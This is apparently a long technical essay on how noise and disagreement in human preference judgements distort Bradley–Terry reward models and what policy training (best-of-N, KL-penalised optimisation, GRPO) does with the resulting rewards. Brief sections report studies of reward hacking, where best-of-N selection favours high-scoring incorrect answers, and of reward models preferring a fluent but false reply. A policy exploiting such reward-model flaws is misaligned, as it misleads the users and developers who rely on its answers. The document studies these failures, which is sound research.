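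A high tie rate makes sense because the watermark is designed to leave quality unchanged. But the rate ranged from 62% for Arabic to 87% for English, even though the comparison was the same in every language. Some of that variation must come from differences between the annotators or between the answers in each language. A higher tie rate among strong responses could likewise come from differences between annotators, unless the same people also judged the weak responses.

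The annotators in this study could record a tie as "both equally good" or "both equally bad", but Sander and colleagues merged the two categories in their analysis. Separate counts still wouldn't be enough to compare tie rates at different levels of answer quality, because one would also need to know how good the answers were in the pairs that didn't tie.

### Efficient coding: discriminating best among familiar responses

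Raters might also discriminate best among the kinds of response they see most often, whether those are good or bad. Neuroscientists call this idea efficient coding. A brain with limited capacity makes the fewest serious mistakes if it devotes most of its precision to the most common values. *Efficient sampling and noisy decisions* (2020) explains that finer discrimination in one part of the range requires coarser discrimination elsewhere.

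Polanía, Woodford and Ruff (2019) applied the idea to preferences in *Efficient coding of subjective value*. Their model treats a person's sense of an item's value as an estimate made from a noisy internal signal. They report that the model explains why people's ratings and choices vary and how confident people are in them. It also predicted a new illusion of preference, which their data confirmed.

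A simple version of efficient coding works as follows. Let F(v) be the share of items in a person's experience that are worse than an item of value v. The brain represents the item by F(v), plus noise of a constant size. If the item improves by a small amount d, the representation moves by about

f(v) × d

where f(v) measures how common items of value v are. The person notices the improvement when this movement is large enough compared with the noise, so the JND is proportional to 1/f(v).

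If the values follow a bell curve, an improvement to an item two standard deviations above or below the average must be about seven times as large as an improvement to an average item for the person to notice it equally often. If f(v) is proportional to 1/v, so that items twice as good are half as common, the JND is proportional to v, which is Weber's law.

Efficient coding therefore predicts that strong responses will be hard to tell apart when they are rare, as they were in Bai and colleagues' data. Unlike Weber's law, it also predicts that discrimination will change with experience.

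| If the explanation is | The same gap is easiest to notice | After raters read many strong responses |
|---|---|---|
| noise that grows with quality | among weak responses | no change |
| efficient coding | among familiar responses | discrimination at the top improves |
| smaller gaps alone | equally at every level | no change |

On this account, part of the problem could go away as language models improve, because strong responses will become common and raters should gradually get better at telling them apart. Raters should also get worse at telling poor responses apart, which matters less if models rarely produce them.

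Frydman and Jin tested efficient coding in choices about money in two preregistered experiments. They changed the distribution of payoffs that people had recently adapted to and measured how this affected demand for a risky lottery. A similar experiment with raters would give one group mostly strong responses and another mostly weak ones for a few weeks, then ask both groups to judge the same pairs.

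The adjustment may be incomplete. *Partial adaptation to the value range* (2019) found that neurons in the macaque orbitofrontal cortex, an area involved in valuing options, adjusted only partly to the values on offer. In a simulation based on these cells, choices earned the highest expected payoff in an intermediate range of values.

Testing the theory on people also requires knowing something about the subjective values that guide their choices. *Sources of confidence in value-based choice* (2021) points out that researchers usually take these from people's ratings, but have only limited access to the values themselves. The paper's model allows each person a different distribution of values. For preference labelling, we would need to know what each rater has been reading, and a rater may see quite different responses at work and at home.

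I find efficient coding at least as plausible as Weber's law for written responses. It needs no physical measure of quality, and it could explain why discrimination would depend on the level of quality. But much of the evidence for it comes from gambles and simple rewards, and judging a long answer involves far more than sensing its value.

### Errors that raters don't see

Raters sometimes choose the worse response because they don't know that it contains an error. This is different from judgement noise. Someone who can't tell 100 grams from 101 will notice a change to 110, but someone who doesn't know how many electors choose the US president will accept 400 as readily as 270. Making the error larger helps only if the new number looks wrong to that person.

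Bai and colleagues describe a test set that includes two replies to a question about how US presidential elections work. One admits ignorance and suggests a web search. The other is fluent, claims to draw on a government website, and wrongly states that there are 270 electors and that 250 votes are enough to win. There are 538 electors, and a candidate needs 270 votes. The researchers classed the honest reply as better, but their preference models strongly preferred the other one. This may be partly because people wrote both replies, while the models had learned only from machine-written text.

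The crowdworkers made similar mistakes. Bai and colleagues had told them that "lying isn't helpful", but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking. The crowdworkers often preferred replies with web links, even when the links didn't work, which they could have checked by clicking.

Collecting more judgements reduces the effect of noise but not that of a hidden error. If each rater has a 60% chance of picking the better of two responses, a majority of 25 independent raters will pick it about 85% of the time. If a persuasive error gives each rater a 70% chance of picking the worse response, the majority will pick the worse one 98% of the time. The pooled choices in JudgmentBench could order most tasks correctly, even though individual lawyers were right only two-thirds of the time, because the lawyers mostly didn't share the same mistakes.

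In JudgmentBench, lawyers with 4 to 7 years of experience picked the higher-level answer 74% of the time, compared with 56% for lawyers with at least 20 years. The senior lawyers may have judged more noisily, relied less on length, or cared less about the qualities that the prompts varied. There were only seven of them, so I would not read much into the difference.

Hidden errors could make raters less accurate among strong responses even if their perception hasn't changed. As models improve, obvious mistakes probably disappear first, and the remaining differences take more knowledge or checking to find. A developer who saw only the fall in accuracy might hire more raters, when the existing ones needed more time, access to sources or training in the subject.

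### The top of a reward model's scale

A computer can check answers to mathematics and programming problems, so researchers can test a reward model on them without human judgement. They often use best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The result depends heavily on the top of the reward model's scale. When N is 64, nearly half of the winning answers score in the top 1% of the answers the language model would write to the same question.

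Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, scored 10,000 answers per problem with six reward models. Correct answers had the higher average score in 89% of cases. But in 71% of cases, correct answers had the higher average while incorrect answers had the wider spread, which can put incorrect answers at the very top.

Suppose there are equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve. Correct answers average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and incorrect answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5.

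| Score above | Share of correct answers | Share of incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 4 | 0.13% | 0.38% |

Correct answers score higher on average than incorrect ones, and they outnumber them by two to one among answers scoring above 1. Among answers scoring above 4, however, incorrect answers outnumber correct ones by nearly three to one. Using this reward model to pick the highest-scoring of five answers would probably help, but picking the highest-scoring of 10,000 would usually give a wrong answer.

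The results in practice were mixed. With one reward model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2, picking from 8,192 answers instead of 32 raised overall accuracy from 33% to 39%. But accuracy fell from 16% to 5% on the cases that Yano and colleagues classed as reward hacking, where picking from more answers eventually makes results worse.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, found fewer failures. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers to each prompt, and checked whether the four top-scoring answers were correct less often than the average answer. This happened in 6 of the 65 combinations of task and reward model, all of which involved writing code. With the reward model InternLM2-7B, picking the top-scoring program out of 32 was 17 percentage points less likely to give a correct result than picking a program at random.

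These two studies are compatible. A wider spread of scores among incorrect answers does harm only if N is large enough for the top score to fall in the range where incorrect answers dominate, and 32 answers may not be enough. Gui and colleagues also averaged over all the prompts in a task, so successes on some problems could mask failures on others.

In their theory, if the errors in a reward model's scores grow with true quality, as Ekman's law proposes for human judgement noise, the highest scores go to excellent answers. Only those answers have scores that vary enough to get that high. In Gui and colleagues' simulations of this case, best-of-N selection never got worse as N rose to 512. When the errors instead grew as quality fell, the highest scores went to bad answers. Selection then got worse as N rose in four of six simulations, and in the worst case it did worse than picking at random.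 One of these failing reward models still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

So noise that grows with quality doesn't push bad responses to the top. The wide spread in scores that Yano and colleagues measured among incorrect answers is closer to the kind that could, but it isn't judgement noise in Thurstone's sense. A reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time, so the spread comes from differences between texts, and answers can be wrong in many more ways than they can be right.

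A developer may not need a special test to find these failures. In Gui and colleagues' real data, ordinary ranking accuracy predicted which combinations would benefit from a limit on N almost as well as a direct measure of the top scores (0.97 versus 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). However, only 9 of the 130 combinations would have benefited, and the simulations show that a reward model can rank most pairs correctly and still fail at the top.

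## What a Bradley–Terry fit does when judgement noise changes with quality

If raters judge strong responses less consistently than weak ones, a reward model fitted to their choices will compress the score differences between strong responses. The amount of compression depends on how fast the noise grows with quality, and a short calculation gives it for two responses of similar quality.

### From noise to reward

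Take two responses to the same prompt, with typical perceived qualities u and u + d, where d is small. As in Thurstone's model, each perceived quality varies from one judgement to the next along a bell curve. Call its standard deviation s(u), the judgement noise at quality u. The two responses have almost the same noise, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 1.41 × s(u). The better response wins with probability

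P ≈ Φ(d / (1.41 × s(u)))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Near zero, Φ is almost a straight line with a slope of 0.40, so

P ≈ 0.5 + 0.28 × d / s(u)

The Bradley–Terry curve is also almost straight there, and a reward gap of g predicts a win rate of about 0.5 + g/4. Training matches the predicted win rate to the observed one, which gives

g ≈ 1.13 × d / s(u)

So a small step in quality adds to the reward in inverse proportion to the noise. To get the reward over a wider range, we add up the small steps:

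r(u) = 1.13 × ∫ du / s(u)

If the noise is constant, the reward is proportional to u. If the noise is proportional to u, the reward grows as the logarithm of u. If the noise grows as u^c, with c between 0 and 1, the reward grows as u^(1 − c). The same integral therefore gives both Fechner's logarithm and Stevens' power function.

| Noise grows as | Reward grows as | Reward gap for 10→20, relative to 80→90 |
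|---|---|---|
| constant | u | 1.0 |
| u^0.5 | u^0.5 | 2.4 |
| u^0.9 | u^0.1 | 4.9 |
| u | log u | 5.9 |
| u^1.5 | a curve that levels off | 14.5 |

In the last row, the reward never passes a fixed ceiling, however good the response is. Values of c slightly below or above 1 are realistic, at least for the senses, because the individual estimates in *How animals discriminate between stimulus magnitudes* fell on both sides of Weber's law.

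Zhou and colleagues use almost the same formula for the senses, defining sensitivity to a change in a stimulus as the slope of the average internal response divided by its noise. They describe three observers who all obey Weber's law. The first has an average response that grows as the logarithm of the stimulus, with constant noise. The second has an average response and noise that are both proportional to the stimulus. The third has an average response that grows as the square of the logarithm, with noise equal to the square root of the average response, as in a simple model of randomly firing neurons. A Bradley–Terry fit to any of these observers' choices would return the logarithm of the stimulus.

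At low firing rates, a neuron's noise grows roughly as the square root of its average rate, and at higher rates it grows in proportion to the average. If judgements of text had noise like this, the reward would grow as the square root of quality among weak responses and as the logarithm of quality among strong ones.

Under efficient coding, the noise is instead lowest for the most familiar responses. In the simple version, the integral is proportional to the share of familiar responses that are worse than the judged response, so the reward is effectively a percentile. This would compress gaps among very bad responses as well as very good ones.

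### Equal gaps of ten

The formula is exact only for close pairs, but the same effect occurs with larger gaps. We can illustrate this with the full bell-curve calculation, setting the noise at 25% of quality.

| Qualities | Standard deviation of the difference | Better response wins | Fitted reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 10 | 5.6 | 96% | 3.3 |
| 90 and 80 | 30.1 | 63% | 0.5 |

The responses in each pair differ by 10 in quality, but one pair's reward gap is about six times the other's. A response would need a quality of 160 for its reward to exceed that of a response of quality 80 by 3.3.

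Whether 0.5 is too small depends on whether u is the quantity that matters. If we measure quality by log u instead, the noise in this example is close to constant for pairs of similar quality, and the reward reflects the gaps accurately. Eisler's equivalence means that pairwise choices can't determine which scale to prefer, so the claim that the reward understates the gap needs a reason from outside the choices.

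If u is the number of minutes a response seems likely to save the user, ten more minutes are worth about as much on top of 80 as on top of 10. The reward therefore understates the better response's lead when both responses save a lot of time. But if u is the number of useful facts in an answer, and each extra fact helps the reader less than the one before, the logarithm may be closer than u to what the developer wants.

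### When one score per response is enough

Such a distortion shows up as a poor fit only when a Bradley–Terry model cannot reproduce the choice probabilities. It can do so if and only if each response can be given a positive number so that the odds of choosing A over B equal A's number divided by B's (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*). Odds then multiply along a chain, so if A beats B by 3 to 1 and B beats C by 3 to 1, A must beat C by 9 to 1.

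Noise that depends only on quality can nearly meet this condition. With noise at 25% of quality, the win rate depends only on the ratio of the two qualities, so one score per response, log u, is enough to determine every win rate. The curve that turns score differences into win rates is almost exactly logistic. For example, with responses of quality 40, 50 and 62.5, each beats the one below it 73% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model then predicts that the best beats the worst in 88.4% of comparisons, and the true figure is 88.7%. Detecting that difference would take tens of thousands of comparisons. A reward model can thus predict choices almost perfectly while compressing the top of the quality range, so the compression can't be detected from its accuracy.

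Pukdee and colleagues also show that the condition holds whenever the winning and losing responses to a prompt come independently from two sources. A developer might take every "chosen" response from a strong model and every "rejected" one from a weak model. The fitted reward for a response is then the logarithm of the strong model's probability of writing it divided by the weak model's. A response that the strong model is three times as likely to write scores log 3, or about 1.1, even though no rater has judged it. The size of a reward gap therefore depends on how the developer built the dataset as well as on the quality of the responses.

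### Noise that varies with the prompt

Judgement noise may also depend on the task. Raters comparing two fixes for a software bug can run both, while raters comparing two haikus have only their impressions to go on. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, analyse a Bradley–Terry model in which each prompt has its own noise level q. The log-odds of choosing A over B are then

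(u_A − u_B) / q

Each prompt therefore has its own arbitrary unit of quality, and the choices identify only the standardised gap, which is the quality gap in units of that prompt's noise.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives an example of the size of the effect. Doubling the noise lowers raters' accuracy on a pair from 90% to 75%. If judgements of haikus are twice as noisy as judgements of bug fixes, the same improvement in quality produces a reward gap of 2.2 for the bug fix and 1.1 for the haiku.

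When noise depends on the prompt or topic, the Bradley–Terry model still fits the choices on each prompt perfectly, but no single curve converts quality into reward. This distortion is harder to correct because a developer would need to know the noise for each prompt or topic. If noise depended on quality alone, a developer who somehow learned the curve could undo it for every response, for example by exponentiating the rewards.

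Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, reached a similar conclusion from how reward models are trained. The model learns only to rank responses to the same request, so a score gap of 1,000 on one request need not reflect a stronger human preference than a gap of 1 on another. They therefore advise against using score gaps to measure strength of preference.

Estimating each prompt's noise directly is rarely possible, because most prompts in preference datasets have only one pair of responses. Khorasani and colleagues instead train a small network to predict a scale for each prompt from its features, using raters' graded answers of how strongly they preferred the better response. They tested the scale in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. With a reward model as the judge, a policy trained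 with learned scales beat one trained with a constant scale in 57.7% of comparisons on 800 prompts.

The improvement suggests that the scales contain useful information, but not necessarily about judgement noise. Khorasani and colleagues say a scale may also reflect errors in the auxiliary models used to estimate it. They prove that, without a correction for length, two prompts with identical strengths of preference can get different scales just because the responses to one vary more in length.

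Comparing responses to different prompts would help to connect the scales. Sun and colleagues recommend these comparisons for another reason. Responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, so raters should label them correctly more often. But a rater may not be able to say whether a haiku is better than a bug fix, and such comparisons may add noise.

### Raters with different amounts of noise

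When raters differ, their combined judgements may not fit the Bradley–Terry model, even on one prompt. Suppose half the raters are careful and half careless, and each group on its own follows the model. Suppose also that responses A, B and C are equally spaced in quality, with A the best.

| Pair | Careful raters | Careless raters | All raters | Prediction from neighbouring pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
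| A over B | 90% | 60% | 75% | 75% |
| B over C | 90% | 60% | 75% | 75% |
| A over C | 99% | 69% | 84% | 90% |

The pooled odds for neighbouring pairs are 3 to 1, so under Bradley–Terry A should beat C by 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. A wins only 84% of the time, because the careful raters already chose A almost always and the careless ones still often choose C. No set of three Bradley–Terry scores reproduces the pooled column.

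Pukdee and colleagues prove that in such cases the fit finds the scores whose predicted win rates are closest on average to the real ones, as measured by KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often raters compared it. In this example, with the same raters and responses, A scores 2.2 above C if the data contain only the neighbouring pairs, 1.9 if they contain all three pairs equally often, and 1.7 if raters compared only A with C.

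### Disagreement as a small difference

Raters may also want different things. If half of them strongly prefer a blunt answer to a diplomatic one, and the other half strongly prefer the reverse, each answer wins 50% of the time. Two nearly identical answers would also split the raters evenly, so the Bradley–Terry model gives both pairs a reward gap of zero. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) write in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that the model can represent disagreement only by shrinking the gap.

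Such disagreement is common. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair. Leaving out pairs that drew only ties and slight preferences, they found that raters disagreed about which response was better in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. In a sample they read closely, over 75% of disagreements involved things like length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt, where either preference was reasonable. Mistakes and hallucinations played a part in only 14% and 24%.

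However, the reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested favoured one response about as decisively when raters disagreed as when they agreed, whereas the theory suggests that the gaps should shrink on contested pairs. One large Bradley–Terry model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, gave its preferred response an average win probability of 84% on pairs where raters agreed and 76% on pairs that most raters had called a tie.

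This is partly because developers often replace several votes with the majority verdict, so a 3–1 split is recorded the same way as a 4–0 vote. In the first dataset, keeping every vote lowered the average win probability on agreed pairs from 79% to 67%, so the gaps shrank generally, but the models still failed to separate contested pairs from agreed ones. The theoretical result describes the best possible fit to many votes on each pair, whereas a network has to predict from the text whether people will disagree, and these networks predicted it poorly.

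Pooling raters' judgements can even reverse the order of two responses. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that standard preference learning combines differing raters by the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the alternatives. Suppose 60 of 100 raters rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. A beats B by 60 to 40. But if raters compare every pair equally often, B wins more comparisons overall, because it always beats C and A does so only 60% of the time. The Bradley–Terry fit then puts B above A by 0.3 and predicts that 58% of raters will choose B over A, when 60% choose A.

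The pooled choices also don't show how opinion is divided. If half the raters rank the responses A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly, just as it would if everyone chose at random. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices can't identify the distribution of preferences among differing raters, and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary.

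Fang and colleagues try to measure disagreement separately from quality. Their reward model gives each response an average and a standard deviation, as in Thurstone's model. Comparisons don't determine the zero or the unit of this scale, so they add two labels for each response, recording whether it clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one. If the bars are at 0 and 10, a response that clears the low bar 98% of the time and the high bar 50% of the time has an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 5. One that clears them 84% and 50% of the time also has an average of 10, but a standard deviation of 10.

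The method outperformed the alternatives tested on four datasets where raters disagreed. It can't show whether u or log u is the right scale, because the two bars determine the average and the noise only if perceived quality follows a bell curve on the scale where the bars are drawn. A bell curve in log u would fit the same clearing rates equally well but give different averages and noise. In the experiments, the labels came from applying two cutoffs to other models' scores, so the fitted noise may be a poor measure of how consistently people judge.

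### Testing the model and learning the curve

With enough data, one can test whether any set of scores fits the observed choices. Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, developed a test for models in which the choice probability is a known function, such as the logistic, of the difference between two scores. They fit the scores to half the data and measure how far the predicted win rates are from those observed in the other half. They then simulate data from models that fit perfectly to see how large a discrepancy chance alone would produce.

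Makur and Singh applied the test to votes between language models on Chatbot Arena, starting with the few that appeared most often and then adding others. With few language models, only about 10% of random splits of the data gave a discrepancy above the threshold, so the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models both fitted well. With 21 language models, about 60% of splits did.

We can't tell from a rejection alone what caused it. The voters may have had different tastes, or they may have favoured whichever answer appeared first. Favouring the first answer can lead to a rejection because the test treats "A shown first" and "B shown first" as separate comparisons, while the models being tested ignore the order. Passing the test doesn't show that the noise is equal either. Noise that grows with quality can pass almost any practical test, as with the responses of quality 40, 50 and 62.5.

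The test drops any pair with fewer than two comparisons in the second half of the data, so it can't be run on most reward-model datasets. A researcher needs at least three responses to one prompt, with every pair compared. More ratings of a single pair wouldn't be enough, because a Bradley–Terry fit can match any win rate between two responses by adjusting the reward gap. In the example of careful and careless raters, detecting the difference between 84% and 90% would take about 220 comparisons of A with C, even if the other two win rates were known exactly.

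Another approach is to learn the link function, the curve that turns score differences into choice probabilities, instead of assuming it. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) alternates between fitting the scores and fitting the curve, assuming only that the curve rises. In *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, Kallus (2025) warns that the wrong link function can bias the inferred rewards and misalign the policy, and develops ways to train a policy when the link is unknown.

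These methods help when, for example, raters occasionally click at random, so that win rates level off below 100%. But they use one curve for every pair, so they can't by themselves correct for differences in noise between prompts. Fitting a flexible curve also can't distinguish u from log u, since both scales can explain the same choices.

### One label per pair

Most of the calculations so far assume that training can match each pair's win rate. When each pair has only one label, training has no win rate to match and must infer the reward gap between two responses from similar pairs. Sun and colleagues prove that a network can still recover the rewards, up to an added constant, if it has enough data and the true reward varies smoothly with the features the network uses.

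With less data, the result depends on how the network generalises. Suppose correcting one kind of mistake always adds 10 to quality, and the corrected answer wins 96% of the time when the answers are weak and 63% when they are strong, as in the example above. A network that learns one fixed bonus for the correction, from equal numbers of weak and strong pairs, will fit the average win rate of about 80%, which gives a reward gap of about 1.4 everywhere. These equal reward gaps happen to match the equal gaps in quality, but the network predicts both sets of choices badly. Only a network that learns how the correction's effect depends on the rest of the answer will reproduce the compression.

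Training can also compress gaps for reasons unrelated to the raters. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, show that how much the network adjusts after each comparison depends on its error in predicting the choice and on how far apart the two responses are in its internal representation. Suppose the network wrongly scores the chosen response 1 point lower on one pair, and correctly scores it 1 point higher on another. If the responses in the second pair are five times as far apart in the representation, that pair can cause an adjustment almost twice as large.

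Pairs of reasoning answers had the smallest distances in the data, often because the two texts were nearly identical apart from one decisive error. Dividing out the distance improved accuracy on the reasoning part of a standard benchmark, sometimes by more than five percentage points. The network may well represent two strong responses just as similarly. If so, it will be slow to learn to separate them, even when every rater sees the difference.

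### Whether order is enough

Much of this may not matter if, as Sun and colleagues argue, a reward model need only rank responses correctly. Any transformation of the true reward that preserves the order has the same best response, even if it predicts choice probabilities badly. They compare such a reward model to neural-network classifiers, which people use for their accuracy despite their overconfidence. They also propose a simpler reward model, a classifier that predicts from a response alone whether it won its comparison. They compare it with the Bradley–Terry model in more than 12,000 training runs.

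The argument holds when noise depends only on quality. For any such noise, the reward rises with u, so compression at the top never changes which of two responses scores higher. Noise that depends on the prompt doesn't change the order within a prompt either. But the spacing between rewards still matters when policy training averages them over prompts. The argument doesn't cover differing tastes, because the fit can then get the order wrong, as the Borda count example shows.

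The proof behind the argument also requires the reward model to match more than 85% of the labels, while InstructGPT's reward models matched about 72%. If raters choose the better of two strong responses only 63% of the time, no model can be expected to match 85% of their choices on such pairs. The model may still order such responses correctly, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

Sun and colleagues also assume that a rater's chance of choosing correctly depends only on the size of the gap in true reward. If the true reward is u, noise that grows with quality violates this assumption, and the order of high-quality responses takes many more judgements to learn. In the example with 25% noise, a single rater has a 96% chance of correctly choosing a response of quality 20 over one of quality 10. Choosing 90 over 80 with the same reliability would take a majority vote of about 45 raters.

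## What policy training does with the reward: order, spacing and trade-offs

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model need only rank responses correctly, which is true for some uses of the reward but not others. Only the order of the scores matters if replacing every score with an increasing function of itself, such as its logarithm, would leave the outcome unchanged. In that case, compression among strong responses does no harm.

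### Picking the best of n responses

Best-of-n sampling depends only on the order of the scores, because an increasing transformation leaves the highest score highest. It picks the third response whether the three scores are 1, 2 and 5 or 1, 2 and 2.01.

Gui and colleagues express this in percentiles. Rank all the responses that the model might write to a prompt by their scores, and let u run from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. The winner's percentile then has the density

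n × u^(n − 1)

The highest-scoring of ten responses is, on average, at about the 91st percentile, whatever the scores are. Its true quality depends on how quality varies with percentile, not on the size of the scores.

Spacing matters again in soft best-of-n sampling, a variant in which the developer picks one of the n responses at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(reward/λ). With λ = 1, the top response has a 94% chance of being picked when the scores are 1, 2 and 5, but only a 42% chance when they are 1, 2 and 2.01. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that, for bounded rewards, this procedure approaches the solution of KL-penalised training as n grows, with a shortfall in reward that shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

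### Exponential weighting under a KL penalty

For each prompt, the best possible policy under the KL-penalised objective is

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Here π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of writing response y, and r(y) is the response's reward. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) shows that the penalised objective equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and π*. That divergence is never negative and is zero only when the policy equals π*, so π* maximises the objective.

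A reward gap of g between two responses therefore multiplies the odds of the better one by exp(g/β). The table shows how often the trained policy writes the better response when β is 0.5 and the starting model is equally likely to write either.

| Qualities | Reward = ln u | Reward = u/10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 20 | 80% | 88% |
| 80 and 90 | 56% | 88% |

With the logarithmic reward, each response's weight is exp(2 × ln u), or u². The odds for the stronger pair are 8,100 to 6,400. With the linear reward, both pairs differ by 1, so the odds are e², or about 7.4 to 1.

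Dividing u by 10 was an arbitrary choice of units. A reward of u/85 would give the better response 56% in both pairs, and a reward of u/14.4 would give it 80% in both. Changing the unit has the same effect as changing β, since multiplying the reward and β by the same number leaves π* unchanged. The comparison between 56% and 88% therefore doesn't show that a linear reward favours the better response more strongly. Whatever the unit, the better response gets the same probability in both pairs under the linear reward and different probabilities under the logarithmic one.

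A fitted reward is measured in units of the raters' noise. When the noise was 25% of quality, the fitted gaps for these pairs were 3.3 and 0.5. With those gaps and the same β, the policy would write the better response more than 99% of the time in the weaker pair and about 74% of the time in the stronger one.

If β is 1 and the starting model has no preference, the policy chooses between two responses at the same rate as the raters. A smaller β exaggerates the raters' preferences. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, mention 0.04 as the default in a widely used training library. With that value in the exponential formula, a 51% preference among raters becomes a 73% preference in the policy, and a 63% preference becomes odds of about 600,000 to 1. At this β, if two responses are equally likely under the starting model, the ideal policy almost always writes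 the higher-scoring one, much as best-of-n would, and the spacing between scores matters less.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case preference collapse, in which minority preferences have almost no effect on the policy. They show that it can happen even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. The starting model's tendencies also carry over to the policy. If raters prefer apples to oranges by 70 to 30, and the starting model already recommends apples 90% of the time, the ideal policy with β = 1 recommends them about 95% of the time.

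Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a bonus for varied responses, chosen so that the ideal policy matches the preference shares implied by the reward model. In tests on two language models, this reduced the mismatch by 29% and 41%. Matching makes sense when raters differ in taste, but there is little reason for the policy to copy a 51 to 49 split that arises because raters can't tell which of two proofs is correct.

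### Averaging over prompts

Suppose two policies, trained on the same three prompts, have moved equally far from the starting model. Policy A improves one response that was already strong, and policy B improves two weak ones.

| | Start | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality on prompt 1 | 60 | 90 | 60 |
| Quality on prompt 2 | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Quality on prompt 3 | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Average of u | 26.7 | 36.7 | 30.0 |
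| Average of ln u | 2.90 | 3.03 | 3.17 |

Policy A scores higher overall if the reward is u, and policy B scores higher if the reward is ln u. Both rewards rank the responses to each prompt in the same order, so that order can't determine which policy is better overall. The result depends on the scale because a single large gain outweighs two small ones under u but not under ln u.

Suppose u is the number of minutes a response saves. Policy A saves one user 30 minutes, and policy B saves two users 5 minutes each. A developer who wants to save as much time as possible should prefer policy A, but a reward model fitted to choices with proportional noise would score policy B higher.

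The formula for π* applies to each prompt separately, so a policy with unlimited flexibility could make all three improvements. A real network uses the same parameters for every prompt and trains for a limited time, so progress on one kind of prompt can reduce progress on another.

The spacing of rewards affects even the ideal policy, because it determines how far the policy moves on each prompt. With β = 0.5 and two responses that were equally likely before training, the earlier reward gaps of 2.2 for a bug fix and 1.1 for a haiku would lead the policy to write the better bug fix 99% of the time and the better haiku 90% of the time. The extra noise in judgements of haikus has the same effect as doubling β for haiku prompts.

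Adding a constant to every reward on one prompt, by contrast, leaves π* unchanged because it raises both policies' average rewards by the same amount.

### How spacing affects the speed of training

The exponential formula describes the policy that training would reach if it ran to completion, but developers often stop well before that. Bai and colleagues used a β of only 0.001 and thought the penalty might have been unnecessary. In such cases, the spacing of the rewards matters mainly because it affects how training proceeds.

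Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study this effect in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, using the variance of rewards among responses the policy is likely to write. If those responses have nearly equal rewards, the rewards give little indication of how to improve the policy. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the average variance to the power −1/3. A reward model that ranks every pair correctly can therefore train a policy more slowly than a less accurate one that separates the responses more widely. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on an imperfect reward sometimes worked better than training on the true reward, because the imperfect one had a higher variance.

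Compression at the top lowers this variance just as the policy improves. If the gaps between the rewards of the policy's responses shrink by a factor of six, roughly the ratio of the 3.3 gap to the 0.5 gap, their variance falls by a factor of 36. The lower bound on training time rises by a factor of about 3.3. The actual slowdown could be larger, since the theorem gives only a minimum.

Multiplying every reward by six would restore the variance among strong responses, but it would also widen the gaps among weak ones. For this reason, Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) proves that subtracting a reward's mean and dividing by its standard deviation makes two reward functions identical if they differ only in zero point and unit. Standardising once over a whole dataset can't remove a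 difference in curvature, such as the one between u and ln u.

### Normalising rewards within a group

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, normalises the rewards separately for each prompt. The policy writes a group of responses to the prompt, and each one gets an advantage, which determines how strongly training makes that response more or less likely:

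advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Subtracting the mean removes any constant that the reward model adds on a particular prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the prompt's unit, so if haikus and bug fixes differ only in how noisily raters judge them, they now influence training equally. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) reports that some implementations for tasks with checkable answers skip the division.

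Vojnovic and Yun point out that in groups of two, only the sign of the reward difference matters. The better response gets an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1, whether their qualities are 10 and 20 or 80 and 90. In larger groups, the advantages still reflect some of the spacing between rewards.

| Qualities in the group | Advantages if reward = u | Advantages if reward = ln u |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 90 | −0.84, −0.56, 1.40 | −1.05, −0.29, 1.35 |
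| 80, 85, 90 | −1.22, 0.00, 1.22 | −1.24, 0.02, 1.21 |

In the second group, the two rewards give almost the same advantages, because a logarithm is nearly a straight line over such a short range. Normalisation therefore undoes most of the compression when the responses in a group are similar in quality, as they may be once the policy is good at a task.

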